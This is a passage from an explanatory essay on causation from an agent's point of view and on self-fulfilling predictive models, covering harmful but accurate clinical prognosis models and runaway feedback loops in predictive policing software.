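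A defender of the Pavlovics could point out that an investigator who varies patients' beliefs has beliefs of her own, which may affect the results. Her enthusiasm might, for example, make everyone in her clinic recover faster. But a further experiment could vary the investigator's beliefs too, by having sceptics run the same trial. Every experiment involves someone with a model, but there is no reason to think that some particular belief must escape every test. The Pavlovics' second condition, that models can't be eliminated as causes, is therefore true of experiments as a whole but often false of the comparison an experiment is designed to make.

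These methods also do not affect which experiments an investigator chooses to run. A perfectly blind trial of one drug provides no evidence about another that the investigator has dismissed.

### Causes from an agent's point of view

Some philosophers think that causal claims reflect a point of view however well we design our experiments. In 1993 Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that A is a cause of B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Barometer readings are correlated with storms, but an agent who moves the needle by hand, without first looking at the sky, has no more reason to expect a storm than before, so on this account the needle is not a cause of storms.

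Menzies and Price modelled this account on a familiar view of colour, as Price (2014) explains in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*. On that view, an object is red if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions. The concept of redness refers to human responses, but this does not mean that sunsets were colourless before anybody could see them. Menzies and Price thought causation depends on our experience as agents in the same way that colour depends on our experience as observers.

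An obvious objection is that the definition is circular, because "bringing about" is a causal notion. Their original reply was that we can learn this notion without already having the concept of a cause. We learn it by doing one thing and thereby achieving another, just as we learn what it is to look red by being shown red things. Price now prefers to say that he is explaining how creatures like us came to think in causal terms, not defining causation. These creatures have to be agents, but they don't have to think of themselves as agents, so a theorist can describe their behaviour in causal language without making the explanation circular.

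Woodward's account is also circular, since his four conditions use causal terms. The defence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that we can check whether something is an intervention on X with respect to Y without knowing whether X causes Y, although we need to know about other causal relationships. In the drug trial, the investigator has to know that the coin doesn't affect recovery except perhaps through the pill, but she doesn't have to know whether the pill works. This seems a good defence, but it implies that no experiment can start from complete causal ignorance. Two investigators who disagree about enough of the background may also disagree about whether an experiment was a proper test.

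Menzies and Price also faced the problem that a free action may not be an intervention, as the barometer example shows. Price accepts this and compares it with a story by the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars about a man in a tie shop who learns to correct his judgements of colour for unusual lighting. Similarly, we usually trust our own actions to reveal causes, and we learn to correct for the cases in which they mislead us. On this view, blinding a trial is one such correction, like taking a tie outside to see it in daylight.

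Another difference is how much causation depends on the kind of agent we are. Price (2005) argues in *Causal Perspectivalism* that causal concepts depend on their user's situation. For example, he compares them to the word "foreigner". People on the two sides of a border use the word in the same sense but apply it to each other, and neither side is wrong. Foreigners are still real, and we can be mistaken about who is one.

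The situation relevant to causation is that of someone making a decision. She treats some matters as open to her choice and everything else as fixed. She has to treat as fixed anything she could find out before deciding, because she can't use something as information for her decision while also deciding it. Humans can have records of the past but not of the future, so we treat the past as fixed and think of causes as coming before their effects. Price imagines agents in a part of the universe where the thermodynamic arrow of time points the other way. They would disagree with us about which of two events was the cause, and he thinks neither side would have the better claim to be right.

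In *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, Fernandes starts from the related puzzle of why causation has a direction when the laws of fundamental physics work in both directions of time in the relevant respects. On her account, causal relations match the relations of evidence that a person has to rely on when she chooses a means to an end.

Causal judgements also vary with one's point of view in more ordinary cases. If a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, we don't usually count a stranger in a distant city among the causes, although the patient would have lived if the stranger had brought the medicine. Woodward admits that this judgement depends partly on which possibilities we take seriously. But he insists that a causal relationship would still hold if our beliefs were different or if we didn't exist, and he calls denying this "a bizarre and magical way of thinking".

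Price doesn't deny that a world without people could contain causes. He says we apply our own standards to such a world, just as we call prehistoric sunsets red. He also argues that Woodward faces the same difficulty in extending causal claims to places where nobody could intervene, such as the inside of the sun. Both need some principle for applying what we have learned from cases we can manipulate to cases we can't.

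In *How do causes depend on us?*, Ismael (2015) responds to this exchange by distinguishing ways in which concepts can depend on facts about their users. The philosopher Jason DeWitt defends a middle position, in which human concerns help us identify causes but the causal relation itself is objective, and he argues that Ismael's view is consistent with it. Lange and Kording are closer to Price. They call causality "operational, contextual, and subjective" and think a theory of it should take the standpoint of an agent with limited knowledge and abilities. Such an agent may find it useful to treat flipping a switch as a free choice that usually turns on the light, even if everything is predetermined.

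If Price is right, causal claims are relative to a kind of agent, and in that respect they lack independent truth. But they are not relative to what an agent believes. Someone who believes a drug works and someone who doubts it both remember the past and make decisions about the future. The standpoint they share favours neither of them, so a blind trial can settle their dispute.

The perspectival view also doesn't depend on learning traps. An agent that had carried out every possible experiment would still have the standpoint of a decision-maker. The praying tribe would be wrong from the standpoint of any agent like us, since anyone who skipped the prayer would still see the sun rise. The view therefore doesn't support the claim that self-confirming models prevent objective knowledge, and it could still be true if that claim were false.

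### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Experimenters can run blind trials when they control the conditions. But many predictive models are used where nobody runs an experiment, and the usual check is whether their predictions are accurate.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has serious side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for those with the best chance of surviving another six months. It builds a model from its records, and the model correctly predicts that patients with slow-growing tumours will live longer. The hospital therefore stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn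 treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

To see how this affects the model's measured accuracy, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours but raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing ones. Researchers often measure accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random survivor a better prognosis than a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. For a model that divides patients into two groups, the AUC equals the average of the sensitivity (here, the share of survivors who were in the group with the better prognosis) and the specificity (the share of deaths that occurred in the other group).

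| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 75% |
| Specificity | 60% | 67% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes 20 additional deaths within six months, but the model appears to perform better than before. It now separates survivors from non-survivors more clearly because the hospital has worsened outcomes for the group that was already doing worse.

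A model that helps patients can also score worse once doctors act on it. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks without the drug, and doctors use the model to give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. Heart attacks fall from 40 to 25, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that judged models by their AUC would withdraw this model and keep the harmful one.

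Checking calibration, or whether predicted rates match actual ones, would reveal that something had changed. The radiotherapy model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be well calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it made no difference to outcomes, either because treatment stayed the same or because it changed only for patients whose outcomes did not depend on it.

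A common response to poor calibration is to retrain the model. The model retrained on the new data would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, which would be correct as long as the hospital kept to its policy. Doctors might take the low figure as further proof that treating these patients is futile, and this false belief would be an off-path error.

Testing the model on held-out records from the hospital's original data wouldn't help, because all those patients had radiotherapy and their records contain no information about what happens without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is to randomise which doctors or clinics can use the model and then compare their patients' outcomes. In the example, 40% of patients would survive with the model and 50% without it. By the usual formula, a trial would need nearly 400 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this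 difference, and more if patients in the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. To find out why the model did harm, the hospital would also have to randomise radiotherapy among patients with fast-growing tumours.

Such a trial is not always possible. A single hospital may have too few clinics to randomise, and a difference in survival before and after the model's introduction could be due to other changes in care. Randomising the treatment itself is ethically acceptable only while doctors are unsure whether it helps. Doctors who are convinced that radiotherapy is futile for fast-growing tumours will not want to expose patients to its side effects, and those who know that it works will not want to withhold it. A false belief can therefore make the experiment that would correct it seem unethical. The best time for a trial is before the hospital changes its policy, when opinions are still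 divided.

The radiotherapy case is invented, but similar rules exist. For example, doctors use the Manchester score to avoid overtreating people with small cell lung cancer who have a poor outlook. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations in which harmful models kept or improved their AUC under quite ordinary conditions, sometimes by more than 0.1. Their theorems cover a simple setting, in which a hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single two-valued feature. The theorems show that an accurate model can still cause harm, but not how often hospitals use harmful models.

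### Patrols that follow the records

Police forces in several American cities have used software that predicts where crime will occur from records of past incidents. Some of those records come from officers on patrol, who can only find crime in the places they visit. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded incident, and its colour shows which of two districts the incident happened in. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn at random determines where the only officer goes, and the ball is then put back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour is added.

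Suppose the districts have the same crime rate, and an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either. The records start with 90 incidents from district A and 10 from district B because police used to patrol mostly in A. Over the next 1,000 days, the officer will spend about 900 days in A and find 90 crimes, and 100 days in B and find 10, so the records will still show nine times as many crimes in A. In the long run, A's share of patrols will almost always settle between 80% and 97%, and where it settles doesn't depend on how much crime there is.

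At this stage, the error resembles the dieter's more than the praying tribe's. The police could divide crimes by visits and get 10% for both districts. They go wrong because their model uses only the crime counts. If they stopped patrolling B altogether, they would no longer collect the data needed to correct the model.

When the rates differ, the consequences are more extreme. Ensign and colleagues prove that if officers find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B's share of patrols will approach 100% in the infinitely long run. But if the records start with 100 incidents from each district, a rough calculation from their model suggests that B would reach a 90% share only after trillions of incidents. With such similar rates, the more realistic danger is that an early imbalance persists.

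Runaway feedback can develop much faster in a system that forgets old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. Each record had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Dividing officers in proportion to estimated crime would have sent 56.7% of them to the district with more crime, but over 1,000 simulated days the model came to send all of them there.

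Using crimes reported by residents reduces the problem because these reports don't depend on where officers go. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, the formula in the paper gives the busier district about 60% of patrols, which is much closer to the correct share. But this assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate.

The paper's remedy is to discard a larger share of the incidents from places that officers visit more often. If 90% of patrols go to A, the system keeps each crime discovered there with a probability of 10% and each crime discovered in B with a probability of 90%. Of the 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, it keeps about nine from each, so the new records correctly show equal rates. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial system, this correction moved the predictions close to the correct shares, though they remained noisy. Ensign and colleagues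 warn that the correction may fail if discovered and reported crimes don't reflect the true rates. It also can't help with a district that officers never visit.

Testing the software on police records left out of its training would not expose the error, since a random fifth of the records would show the same nine-to-one ratio as the rest. Sending some patrols to randomly chosen districts would expose it, and one patrol in ten might be enough. But a random patrol may leave a dangerous area without an officer and subject people in a quiet one to searches for the sake of data. Patrols may also deter crime, in which case even a random patrol changes the amount of crime it is supposed to measure.

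A confidential survey of residents avoids most of these problems because the number of drug users it finds doesn't depend on how many the police have caught. Lum and Isaac's estimates of drug use came partly from public health surveys. Policing could still affect survey answers if residents of heavily patrolled districts are more afraid to admit to using drugs.
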